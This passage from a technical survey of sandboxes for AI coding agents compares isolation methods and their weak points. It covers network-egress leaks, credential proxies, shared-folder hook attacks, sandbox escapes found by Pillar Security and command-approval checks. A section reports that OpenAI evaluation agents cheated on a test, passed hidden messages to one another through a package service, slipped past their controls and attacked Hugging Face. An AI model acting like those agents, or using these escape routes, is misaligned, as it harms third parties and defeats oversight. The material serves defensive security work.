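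Hugging Face's documentation is inconsistent about how much protection the executor provides. The tutorial for version 1.13.0 calls it "certainly not watertight, as no local python sandbox can really be". When Hugging Face added a check on the values that operations return, it repeated that local execution is never completely safe. The reference manual for version 1.25.0, *Python code executors*, came out after both vulnerabilities, yet it calls the same component "suitable for running untrusted code". A deployer who reads only the manual will think they have a guarantee. The tutorial's description fits the record better. The executor is a best-effort safeguard, because Hugging Face fixes reported escapes but doesn't promise that there are no others.

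JFrog recommends against using the local executor and suggests the one based on WebAssembly. The manual also lists executors that run the code in a Docker container or on a hosted service. All of these executors must return results to the user's machine. Python programs often exchange objects in the pickle format, which can run code when loaded, so a compromised sandbox could attack the host through the results it returns. By version 1.25.0, these executors accepted only a safer format unless the user chose otherwise. Snyk, a security company that tracks flaws in open-source packages, lists a pickle vulnerability in smolagents with no fixed version. The maintainers had closed the report as a duplicate of another.

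### Operating-system sandboxes

A program must make a *system call* to the kernel to read a disk or use a network, and operating-system sandboxes apply their policy at that point. When the malicious package tries to open the key file, the kernel checks the policy and returns an error. This works the same way whether the package contains Python, JavaScript or machine code, so there is no need to block routes to the file within each language. Any programs the package starts are under the same restrictions.

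| Mechanism | System | What it restricts | What its makers promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seatbelt | macOS | Files, network and other operations, according to a written policy | Apple marks the command that applies a custom policy as deprecated |
| bubblewrap | Linux | What the program can see: it gets its own view of files, processes and network | No ready-made policy; the protection depends on the options the caller chooses |
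| seccomp | Linux | Which system calls the program can make, though not which files they name | A tool for people who build sandboxes, and not a sandbox by itself |
| Landlock | Linux | Files and, in newer versions, some network connections | A way for any program to restrict itself and limit the harm from bugs or malicious behaviour |

The makers of the Linux tools promise only a mechanism, and the protection it gives depends on the policy its user writes. Anthropic wrote the policy for Claude Code, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the workspace, and it blocks network access by default. Under this policy, a malicious package on the laptop could read the server keys, and only the network rule would stop it from sending them out.

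The trusted computing base includes the kernel, the policy and the program that starts the sandbox. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply the restrictions to each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected instruction, or a tired user's click, can cause this process to run a command without the restrictions. Anthropic has open-sourced the sandbox, so outsiders can examine it and use it for other programs.

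The kernel is by far the largest part of this base. It enforces the policy on the untrusted program while also processing that program's requests, any of which might trigger a bug. A flaw behind a single permitted system call can defeat the whole policy. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026. Many are in drivers and features that a sandboxed program can't reach, and a seccomp filter can block access to more.

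### Containers

A container uses several of these kernel mechanisms to isolate a program that comes packaged with its own files. The program gets its own view of files, processes and network, a limit on memory and processor time, and only some of an administrator's powers. A seccomp filter blocks less common system calls. The malicious package can't open the key file because the container's view of the disk doesn't include it.

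However, the requests still go to the host's kernel. Docker's default filter permits 361 system calls unconditionally, so a large part of that kernel remains open to attack. The trusted computing base also includes the *runtime*, the program that sets up the container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify 13 of the 16 published vulnerabilities in runc, the most common runtime, as escapes. At least six of the 16 came from the stage when runc arranges the container's view of the system's own files.

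Deployers can also turn off a container's protections. Docker's "privileged" mode, meant for programs that need to manage the machine, disables most of them. Docker's documentation describes containers as quite secure by default, especially when the programs inside run without administrator rights. This is weaker than a commitment to defend the container boundary, and Microsoft also makes no such commitment for Windows containers that share a kernel. The UK AI Security Institute used a test called SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether AI models can break out of containers, and reports in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* that advanced models often succeeded by exploiting common configuration mistakes.

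### gVisor and the second kernel

gVisor, which Google develops, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the *Sentry*, is an ordinary program that reimplements much of Linux. When the malicious package asks for the key file, gVisor intercepts the system call and passes it to the Sentry, whose own list of files doesn't contain the keys. The host's kernel never receives the request.

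The Sentry needs some things from the host, such as memory, but a seccomp filter limits it to 84 system calls. An attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that one of those calls can reach. The Sentry is also harder to take over than a conventional kernel of the same size, because Google wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. The host's kernel is still part of the trusted computing base, but a hostile program can reach much less of it.

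This slows programs that make many system calls, and programs that need a feature the Sentry lacks may not run. gVisor's developers aim to protect the host against attacks through system calls. They rely on the host's own defences to prevent timing leaks through shared processor hardware. The seL4 proofs did not cover such leaks either.

Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service. The company has to protect its own infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. The code does not run on the user's computer, so a breach would not expose the files stored there.

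### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor keeps the guest from addressing the host's memory. Even if the malicious package takes full control of the guest kernel, it won't find the key file there. To get further, it has to attack the *virtual machine monitor*, the host program that runs the virtual machine and imitates devices such as a disk and a network card. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with very few imitated devices, so it starts quickly and leaves less to attack.

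Amazon wrote the microVM monitor Firecracker for its cloud services Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' code. It has about 85,000 lines of code, far fewer than a mainstream operating system. According to its design documents, Firecracker treats everything in the guest as malicious from the moment it starts. A filter limits Firecracker to 55 system calls, so someone who takes over the monitor still has only restricted access to the host.

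The trusted computing base consists of the processor, the Firecracker monitor and the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines. The rest of the host's kernel matters only if an attacker breaks the monitor first. The security claim also depends on the deployer following Amazon's instructions to start Firecracker through a companion program that confines it and to configure the host against hardware leaks.

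### Five sandbox products compared

An isolation method that is strong in principle can still be weak in a particular product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products that people use to run AI-written code. They ran probes inside each product, installed with its default settings on the same kind of Linux server. They also read the products' source code, public vulnerability records and release histories. Their threat model assumes one organisation running hostile code on its own machines.

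| Product | Isolation | Escape flaws among all published flaws, two years to May 2026 | Host details leaked, of 28 | Hardening measures the deployer can't add, of 7 | Updates to the isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Second kernel | 0 of 3 | 2 | 1 | Current |
| e2b, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 | None for 399 days |
| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 | None for 471 days |
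| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | None published | 0 | 0 | Every 1–3 months |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 4 of 4 | 10 | 5 | Current |

The flaws are in the isolation software, not in the products built on it. An "escape" is a flaw that might let code cross to the host, whether or not anyone has demonstrated a full attack.

*Attack surface.* Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that earlier attacks had used. It reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox, 11 in Daytona and 12 in arrakis. The similar scores of arrakis and Daytona don't mean similar danger. Code in a microVM such as arrakis mostly reaches the features of the guest kernel, which an attacker can damage without touching the host, whereas code in Daytona reaches the host's own kernel. Leaked information is better evidence of this difference, since a program inside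 Daytona could read the host's kernel version and the serial numbers of its disks.

Systems with a small attack surface didn't reliably have few escape vulnerabilities. Firecracker has the tightest system-call filter of the five, yet both of its recent flaws were escape vulnerabilities, one in the code that emulates a device and the other in the companion program that confines the monitor. The filter limits what an attacker can do after compromising the monitor, but it doesn't remove bugs from the monitor's own code. Nobody had published a complete takeover of a host through either flaw.

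The counts are also too small to rank the engines. They total 11 flaws across all five, and they depend on how hard people have looked. libkrun has no published flaws, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its security and no sign of *fuzzing* (running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail), so they treat its risk as unmeasured. Of the five, only gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing programs, but its automatic checks compile them without running them. One of these programs covers the component where an outside auditor found the escape flaw in 2026. Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker internally, but outsiders can't check this.

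The makers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. Researchers had agreed to stay silent until the fix was ready, so these dates don't show how quickly the flaws were repaired. The long delays came afterwards, when some products built on this software didn't adopt the new versions. arrakis stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor while 12 newer ones appeared, two of which fixed serious flaws. Self-hosted e2b had gone at least 44 days without adopting an available fix for one of the Firecracker escapes. Customers of e2b's own cloud service can't tell which version they are using. Daytona had the weakest isolation but received its fixes promptly.

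gVisor's developers release the fix first and announce the flaw later. For four recent flaws, the gap was between 165 and 458 days. Deployers who update continuously are protected before attackers can read about the flaw, but those who stay on an old version don't learn for months that they need to move.

*Room for hardening.* A deployer may want to add protections such as a seccomp filter or a limit on the number of processes. Deployers could not add five of the seven measures to Daytona without changing its source code, four of them because Daytona always started its containers in privileged mode. Andronchik and Lokhmakov inferred most of these results from source code rather than by trying each measure on a running product. Prasakis notes that Daytona moved its development into private repositories in June 2026, so outsiders can't check newer versions this way.

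Andronchik and Lokhmakov assessed whether each product resists escape, hides the host, accepts extra hardening and receives fixes, but declined to rank the products overall. No product passed on all four criteria without reservations, and only gVisor did so on escape. The assessment covered default settings in May 2026 and included no attempted attacks. It also left out attacks between customers who share a machine and leaks through the processor. A cloud company that rents sandboxes to strangers would need evidence on both.

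The update figures may be the most useful result for the single-organisation deployer, who can act on them. Someone who runs arrakis or e2b on their own servers can install a newer version of the isolation software, or ask for one before relying on the product, but can do much less about the design of a kernel.

### What a virtual machine adds on a laptop

SideKernel, Prasakis's own sandbox, runs coding agents on a Mac inside a microVM. The developer runs one command in the project folder to start a small Linux virtual machine with that folder inside it. The threat model assumes that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and has full control of the virtual machine.

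Under Seatbelt, a malicious package sends its requests to the macOS kernel, which can open the file holding the server keys and must apply the policy correctly every time. Under SideKernel, the package sends them to a Linux kernel in a virtual machine that doesn't contain the file. To reach the Mac, even a package with administrator rights in the guest would have to break the virtual machine monitor, which SideKernel builds on Apple's virtualisation software.

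The agent's own login credentials also stay outside the virtual machine, so code running inside it can't steal them. A small program on the Mac intercepts the agent's requests to its model provider and adds the credentials. The one exception is a first login from inside the sandbox, after which SideKernel moves the credentials to the Mac's password store and deletes them from the virtual machine.

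The agent can still read, change or destroy anything in the project folder, and it can access the network unless the user switches it off. Prasakis accepted these and some smaller risks for convenience. An informal survey had suggested that convenience mattered. Of 68 people who used coding agents, only 26 currently ran them in any kind of sandbox, and 21 of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said they had never considered it. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional and university contacts, and a third worked in security, so the share of developers in general who sandbox their agents is probably lower.

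Prasakis compared SideKernel with similar products on 23 tasks, such as sharing a file or keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes, a free but closed-source product, each handled 19, and three others handled 12. Prasakis was both the developer and the only tester. The tasks measure convenience rather than security, and the case for SideKernel's security is based on its architecture, because nobody has formally reviewed the implementation.

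A separate kernel also has drawbacks. Since the guest runs Linux, a developer can't use it to test a native Mac application. Another problem appeared with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work whose first version ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, because the isolation that contains the agent also keeps the software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

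In the same article, from May 2026, Anthropic wrote that standard components such as hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor had held up across its products, while the software it built around them had flaws. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, two worked outside the guest kernel and would still work if the agent became administrator of the guest, while the other four relied on the guest kernel. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers disclosed a breach of this sandbox in July 2026. The sandbox had relied on the guest kernel to keep the agent away from a connection to the Mac's files, and the kernel failed to do so. When a design relies on the guest kernel in this way, that kernel is part of the trusted computing base, and the deployer again depends on an ordinary Linux kernel having no exploitable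 flaw.

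## What passes through a sandbox's permitted openings

The agent that fixes the failing test has to receive the project's files, download packages and return its edits. It may also need a key to fetch private code from the company's server. The deployer must therefore leave openings in even the strongest virtual machine. Such a machine can guarantee at most that code inside it can't affect anything outside except through these openings, and everything useful the agent does goes through them.

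Vercel, a cloud company, sells a microVM sandbox for running code written by people or agents. Writing for the company, Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that containment can fail even when the virtual machine works as designed. If a source file contains a hidden instruction to upload private code, an agent with an open network connection can follow it without anyone attacking the virtual machine. A deployer therefore has to consider what someone could do through each permitted opening, even if the rest of the sandbox were perfectly secure.

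### What the operating system enforces in Claude Code

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, which the agent sends to the laptop's command line, and any programs those commands start. When the agent runs the tests, the operating system restricts the test program and every package it loads. Anthropic explains that these limits hold whatever the model chooses to run, even if a command does more than its name suggests.

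Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands, but its built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside it. These tools follow *permission rules*, which Claude Code checks before a tool runs. If the developer wants to hide the file with the server keys, a sandbox setting that forbids reading it stops shell commands from opening it, but the built-in reading tool still can. A permission rule blocks both, because Claude Code also applies these rules to the sandbox. The sandbox's list of allowed domains also doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

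Several helper programs also run outside the sandbox, with all the user's rights. They include *hooks*, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, and local *MCP servers*, which give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. The user can list commands that always do so, which is the usual solution for tools that don't work inside it, such as Docker. If one of these commands relies on a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it without restrictions. The agent may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the user's settings, the retry needs approval from a person, approval from a classifier, or no approval at all. A rule that approves a command in advance also approves its retry, so a developer who allowed a command expecting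 the sandbox to contain it has also allowed it to run outside.

Once the user switches on the sandbox, the guarantee covers shell commands that run inside it. A deployer can turn off the retries. To isolate the helpers and built-in tools as well, the company recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separately published sandbox software.

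### Shared folders

Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. This permission is broader than it sounds, because a project folder contains many files that determine what other programs run. These include build scripts, editor settings that can start programs, and *Git hooks*, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs at moments such as saving a change. A malicious package can alter one of these files from inside the sandbox. The developer's editor or Git then runs the altered file outside the sandbox, with access to the keys.

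Anthropic partly addresses this by protecting certain files inside the writable folders. The operating system blocks sandboxed commands from changing Claude Code's settings and hooks, shell startup files, the settings folders of common editors, and Git's hooks and configuration. Otherwise, a command could grant itself new permissions or plant a program for Claude Code to run outside the sandbox. The user can't exempt individual files and can remove the protection only by turning off all the sandbox's file restrictions.

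The protection is still a list of dangerous files in an otherwise open folder, and the list can't include files that the agent has to edit. If a malicious package adds a line to a test file while the agent is repairing it, that line runs with the developer's full permissions when they later run the tests in their own terminal. Folder rules can't prevent this, because the agent's task was to change the test file. The developer's only protection is to read the changes before running them.

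Docker's sandboxes for agents run each agent in a microVM, where it has administrator rights and can install any software. Because a microVM is a virtual machine, it isolates the agent more strongly than Claude Code's sandbox does. In Docker's direct mode, however, the project folder inside the virtual machine is the developer's real folder, so the agent's edits take effect on the laptop immediately. Docker warns that these edits can include Git hooks, editor tasks and build files, and that Git hooks don't show up in Git's ordinary list of changes, so a careful reviewer could miss them. Claude Code's sandbox, though weaker, prevents shell commands from altering those hooks.

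Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the virtual machine can read but not change the original folder and the agent works on a private copy. The developer then chooses which changes to bring back. They still have to review the code, but they can do so before any program on the laptop acts on the files.

Sandboxes can also affect one another through shared folders. Docker lets several sandboxes share a store of *skills*, which are instructions and scripts for agents. A sandbox with write access can change the skills that an agent in another sandbox later uses. Docker says that this puts all participating sandboxes inside the same trust boundary. Its documentation describes the store as read-only by default in one place and writable by default in another, so deployers should check which applies to their installation.

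### Network egress

A shell command in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a *proxy*, a program on the laptop that runs outside the sandbox and forwards connections to approved hosts. The list of approved hosts starts empty. A program that ignores the proxy can't connect even to an approved host. The proxy refuses to connect to an approved name if it points to the laptop itself or to the internal address where cloud machines fetch their credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address the name pointed to.

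The commands can reach the network only through the proxy, so the protection the allowlist gives depends on how much of each connection the proxy can read. Most traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages. When a program opens a TLS connection, it sends the name of the host it is connecting to, and everything after the opening exchange is encrypted. Claude Code's proxy checks that name against the allowlist and, if it matches, forwards the encrypted data without reading it.

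One weakness of filtering connections by site name is that the untrusted program supplies the name. Large hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same machines, and the hosting company determines which site answers. A connection can therefore carry the name of an approved site on the outside and a request for a different site inside, a mismatch known as *domain fronting*. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, which documents a filter of this kind, notes that many hosting companies reject such requests but that the firewall doesn't prevent them by default.

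A bigger problem, which requires no mismatch, is that some approved sites let anyone open an account. If the allowlist includes github.com, where millions of people store code, a malicious package can upload the company's source code to the package author's account there without contacting an unapproved host. Anthropic warns about broad domains for this reason and makes the deployer responsible for allowing only trusted ones. Docker's default list has entries that cover whole families of services, including everything under Google's googleapis.com, and Docker advises users to remove the entries they don't need.

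A proxy can check requests more thoroughly if it decrypts the traffic. The framework author makes the sandbox trust a certificate authority that belongs to the proxy, which can then read each request, check it and encrypt it again for its destination. Cloudflare (2026) built this into its sandboxes in April 2026, giving each sandbox its own authority and keeping the private key outside the sandbox. Vercel decrypts traffic only for domains where the deployer has set a rule for handling requests. Such a rule can require the hostname inside the encrypted request to match the one visible outside it, or allow requests only to certain pages. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic so that the proxy can insert credentials, but it doesn't filter content.

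A proxy that decrypts traffic handles the content of every connection, which makes it a more attractive target. It also can't detect every leak, because a request to an approved host is, in Lampson's terms, a legitimate channel, and a program can hide a key in the wording of a request that looks ordinary.

Allowlists can also fail at their strictest settings. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in the package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. The package didn't properly enforce network restrictions if a policy allowed no domains, so a deployer who had asked for no network access could have had less protection than one who had approved a single site. The developers fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

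If a deployer allows a range of IP addresses and no domain names, Vercel's firewall still lets the sandbox look up any domain name, and a program can send data out inside those lookups. Vercel documents this and recommends blocking all network access where such a leak matters.

### The October 2026 finding on Vercel Sandbox

All these rules concern the first server that a sandbox contacts. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports for the news site The Record on research that the security startup AIR published on 12 October 2026. AIR's researchers could get data out of Vercel Sandbox through an approved server, which passed it on to a server that the deployer had never allowed. The sandbox itself never contacted the second server, but the result contradicts the assumption that data sent to an approved destination stays there.

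A month earlier, Vercel had written in its documentation that traffic flows only to endpoints that serve the approved name. AIR's demonstration didn't contradict this, because the sandbox's own traffic went only to such an endpoint. But on the same page, Vercel recommends the firewall for letting untrusted code handle user data "without a risk of it getting exfiltrated". A filter on the first connection can't guarantee that, because it doesn't control where the data ends up.

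Vercel's reply is known only through AIR, whose co-founder, Niv Hoffman, told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it wasn't yet clear how it would fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to The Record's request for comment. Hoffman said that the leak was very hard to patch and that AIR had found no sign of anyone exploiting it, though it couldn't rule this out.

The reply matters because Vercel has effectively declared its network filter a security boundary. In a 2026 challenge with a $1 million prize, Vercel stated that isolation holds only if both the microVM and the host's network controls hold. Judged by what a maintainer commits to fixing, this flaw is in scope. It may still be impossible to fix from inside the firewall, because Vercel doesn't control how other people's servers behave.

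Deployers can reduce this exposure by limiting when the network is open. Tuttle recommends installing packages during a trusted setup stage and cutting off the registry before any generated code runs, so that no approved server is left to pass the data on. This suits the test-fixing agent if the developer knows in advance which packages it needs. But some package managers run a package's scripts during installation, so hostile code may run while the network is still open. The developer should therefore keep private data out of the sandbox until setup has finished.

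### Credentials and sockets

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the disk by default, including server keys. The framework has no built-in list of credential files, so the user has to name each file or variable that commands must not read.

Hiding a key completely doesn't work if the agent needs it for the task, for example to fetch private code from the company's server. For this case, Docker, Vercel and Cloudflare offer a proxy outside the sandbox that adds the real key to outgoing requests. SideKernel uses the same arrangement for the agent's own login, and Claude Code has it as an option that the user must set up.

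A malicious package then can't steal the key, but it can use the key while the sandbox is running, because the proxy adds it to any matching request and can't tell which program in the sandbox sent the request. The potential harm depends on what the key permits, which could include deleting code on the server. Tuttle therefore advises that injected keys should allow only the operations that the task needs.

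Configuration also matters. In Claude Code, the user can name the hosts that may receive a real key. If they name none, the proxy adds the key to requests for every approved host. The user can also have Claude Code replace just the secret part of a file with a placeholder, by giving a text pattern that matches it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux fails open by default and leaves the file unchanged, so commands can read the real contents. Anthropic suggests a stricter setting for anyone who isn't sure that the pattern will match.

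Programs on one machine also communicate through *sockets*, connection points that often look like files. Code that can reach a socket can send requests to the program behind it, which may have far more rights than the code. Docker's background service, for example, can start a container with access to any folder on the laptop. Anthropic warns that allowing a sandboxed command to use this service's socket effectively gives the command access to the host machine. On Linux, Claude Code blocks these sockets only if the user has installed an optional filter.

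Docker's agent sandboxes avoid this problem by running a separate copy of the service inside each virtual machine, with no connection to the one on the laptop. But they do pass through the socket for the developer's *SSH agent*, if the developer's environment has one. An SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) is a program that holds the developer's login keys and signs login requests with them. Code in the virtual machine can't read the keys, but it can request signatures, which is enough to log in as the developer on any server that accepts the keys and that the network policy lets the sandbox reach. A developer who keeps keys out of the sandbox may not realise that code inside it can still use them.

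### Programs outside that act on the agent's files

In July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security published seven ways to get past the boundaries of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that in almost every case the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or relied on it, so the agent didn't need to break the sandbox itself. The trusted programs were ordinary development tools, such as editor extensions that inspect a project when it opens.

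An attacker would start with prompt injection, for instance in a project's introductory notes. The table groups the seven findings by which assumption failed.

| Assumption that failed | Tools affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings are harmless data (four findings) | Cursor (three), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its severity |
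| The list of forbidden operations covers every way out | Antigravity | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its severity |
| A command with a harmless name has harmless effects | Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a reward for a high-severity bug |
| The agent can't use a powerful background service | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fixed, with a public advisory |

Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity flaws on the grounds that they were hard to exploit, since an attacker would have to deceive the developer or get them to trust a malicious project. It also called one of the reports "of exceptional quality". According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw. In the article's account, Pillar responded that developers run this risk every day when they open other people's projects.

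Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover between programs, so it benefits if the problem seems large, but the fixes and the reward suggest that the other vendors took the findings seriously. Google's argument is a reasonable way to decide what to repair first. The guarantee still fails, because a threat model for coding agents has to include hostile text in a project, so an attack that needs a malicious project comes from someone in T.

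These fixes may not last, because after a vendor stops the agent from writing one kind of settings file, the next editor extension may read a different kind. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend policies that refuse by default and, wherever possible, running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. They also suggest recording which files the agent wrote, so that other programs can treat those files as untrusted. A deployer can get some of this protection without waiting for the vendor by having the agent work on a separate copy of the project, as in Docker's clone mode.

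An agent can call MCP servers directly, without leaving a file for them to find. In Docker's product, the agent runs in a virtual machine, but local MCP servers run on the laptop with the laptop's permissions. Docker tells users to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host. If one of them offers a tool that can read any file, the agent can read any file, however well the virtual machine works.

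### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

A package registry is one of the first things deployers allowlist. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first reached the internet through an internal package service. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation.

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which caused most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access, but many could install packages from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service. OpenAI set this up so that the containers wouldn't need to contact public registries.

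The agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, because they were trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
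|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another in the package service. By 26 May some have reached the internet through it, and an internal team notices both |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the evaluation. The on-call team advises that it doesn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity makes the service unavailable. OpenAI finds the compromise, rebuilds the service and reports the flaw to JFrog |
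| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its security evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. It connects the two cases on 20 July, informs Hugging Face and goes public the next day |

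At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in partly with login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. On 19 July, agents also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

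The main assumption that failed was that the package service was safe to reach. OpenAI's network controls covered the connections that containers made themselves, but the service could make connections on their behalf. This made the service, a large and unverified program, part of the trusted computing base. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, as they were meant to even after the container was breached. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to contact.

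OpenAI also assumed that separate runs were isolated, but many runs used the same login for the package service, so an agent in one run could leave a message for an agent in another. According to OpenAI, the agents built their first message board using only this login, without exploiting any flaw. They used later boards to share credentials and working methods, so one agent's discovery became available to the rest.

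Alerts were supposed to catch whatever got through the sandbox. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, monitoring let staff trace the activity to the right evaluation, but they allowed it to continue. After the outage in July, they removed the shared login and blocked the flaw they had found. The evaluations then resumed with the package service still in place, and the next day the agents got through it again using a different flaw. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw but still assumed the service was safe to use. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time about the message board or understand what the contact between agents meant.

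OpenAI began changing the environment on 20 July. It removed the package service, required a microVM for every workload of this kind and at first blocked all outbound traffic. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Its longer-term design assumes that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control. The code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, but tasks that need web content can use a controlled cache. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

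OpenAI has tightened its rule on alerts and now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also building tools that would stop an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. The company estimates that its current monitoring, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate probably overstates how well the monitoring would work on an unfamiliar incident, because its makers tested it on one they had already studied.

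The web cache is still an opening. In May, agents in a different research workload used the cache OpenAI had at the time to create files on Hugging Face with other people's credentials. The new design is safer only if the cache now blocks such requests, including ones its designers haven't thought of.

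## Approval prompts, command lists and classifiers as best-effort checks

A sandbox can limit which servers the test-fixing agent contacts, but the connection the agent needs to deliver its fix also lets it overwrite a colleague's work. Telling these actions apart requires comparing each one with what the user asked for. In coding agents, a person can approve each command, a rule can compare the command's text with a list, or a classifier can judge whether the action fits the task. A *probe* works earlier, scanning what the agent reads for planted instructions.

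### Approval by a person

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The user sees the proposed command and approves or rejects it. This protects the laptop if the user reads the command, can tell what it will do and knows whether the task calls for it.

Even a careful reader of an approval prompt may not know what a command will do, because the prompt doesn't show the command's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

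Many users also approve almost everything. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove inattention, since most commands are harmless, but the same announcement reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval. Knowing the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 70% of those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

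### Rules that match a command's text

In Claude Code, a rule such as `git log *` covers every command that starts with those words. *Deny* rules block matching commands, *ask* rules prompt the user to approve them and *allow* rules let them run. Claude Code applies the rules in that order and checks each part of a chained command separately, so a forbidden command can't run by being chained to a permitted one.

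Deny rules always treat the same command the same way, so a deployer could guarantee that no command whose text matches a rule will run. But if the deployer wants to stop the agent from pushing code, a rule may miss some of the several ways to write a push. Anthropic explains that a deny rule covers the form the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a guide to agents in the VS Code editor, calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", partly because obfuscated commands can evade the matching.

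Course slides from UT Austin point out that allow rules govern the agent's tool calls but not the processes those calls start. If the developer allows `npm test`, a malicious package that the tests load can do anything the sandbox permits.

A user can tell Claude Code in conversation not to push, but that instruction may disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule for a "hard guarantee", a phrase that could mislead a deployer. It is right in the sense that a deny rule doesn't depend on a model's memory or judgement. But for limits that hold however the agent words the command, Anthropic's guide to rules recommends the sandbox.

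### Classifiers and probes

A classifier, usually a language model, receives the user's request, the proposed action and a written policy, and returns a verdict. It can recognise a dangerous command in a form that nobody listed, and it can take into account whether the user asked for the action. Its verdicts are less predictable than a rule's. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code's classifier checked the same 24 unauthorised actions three times and allowed 13, 10 and 16.

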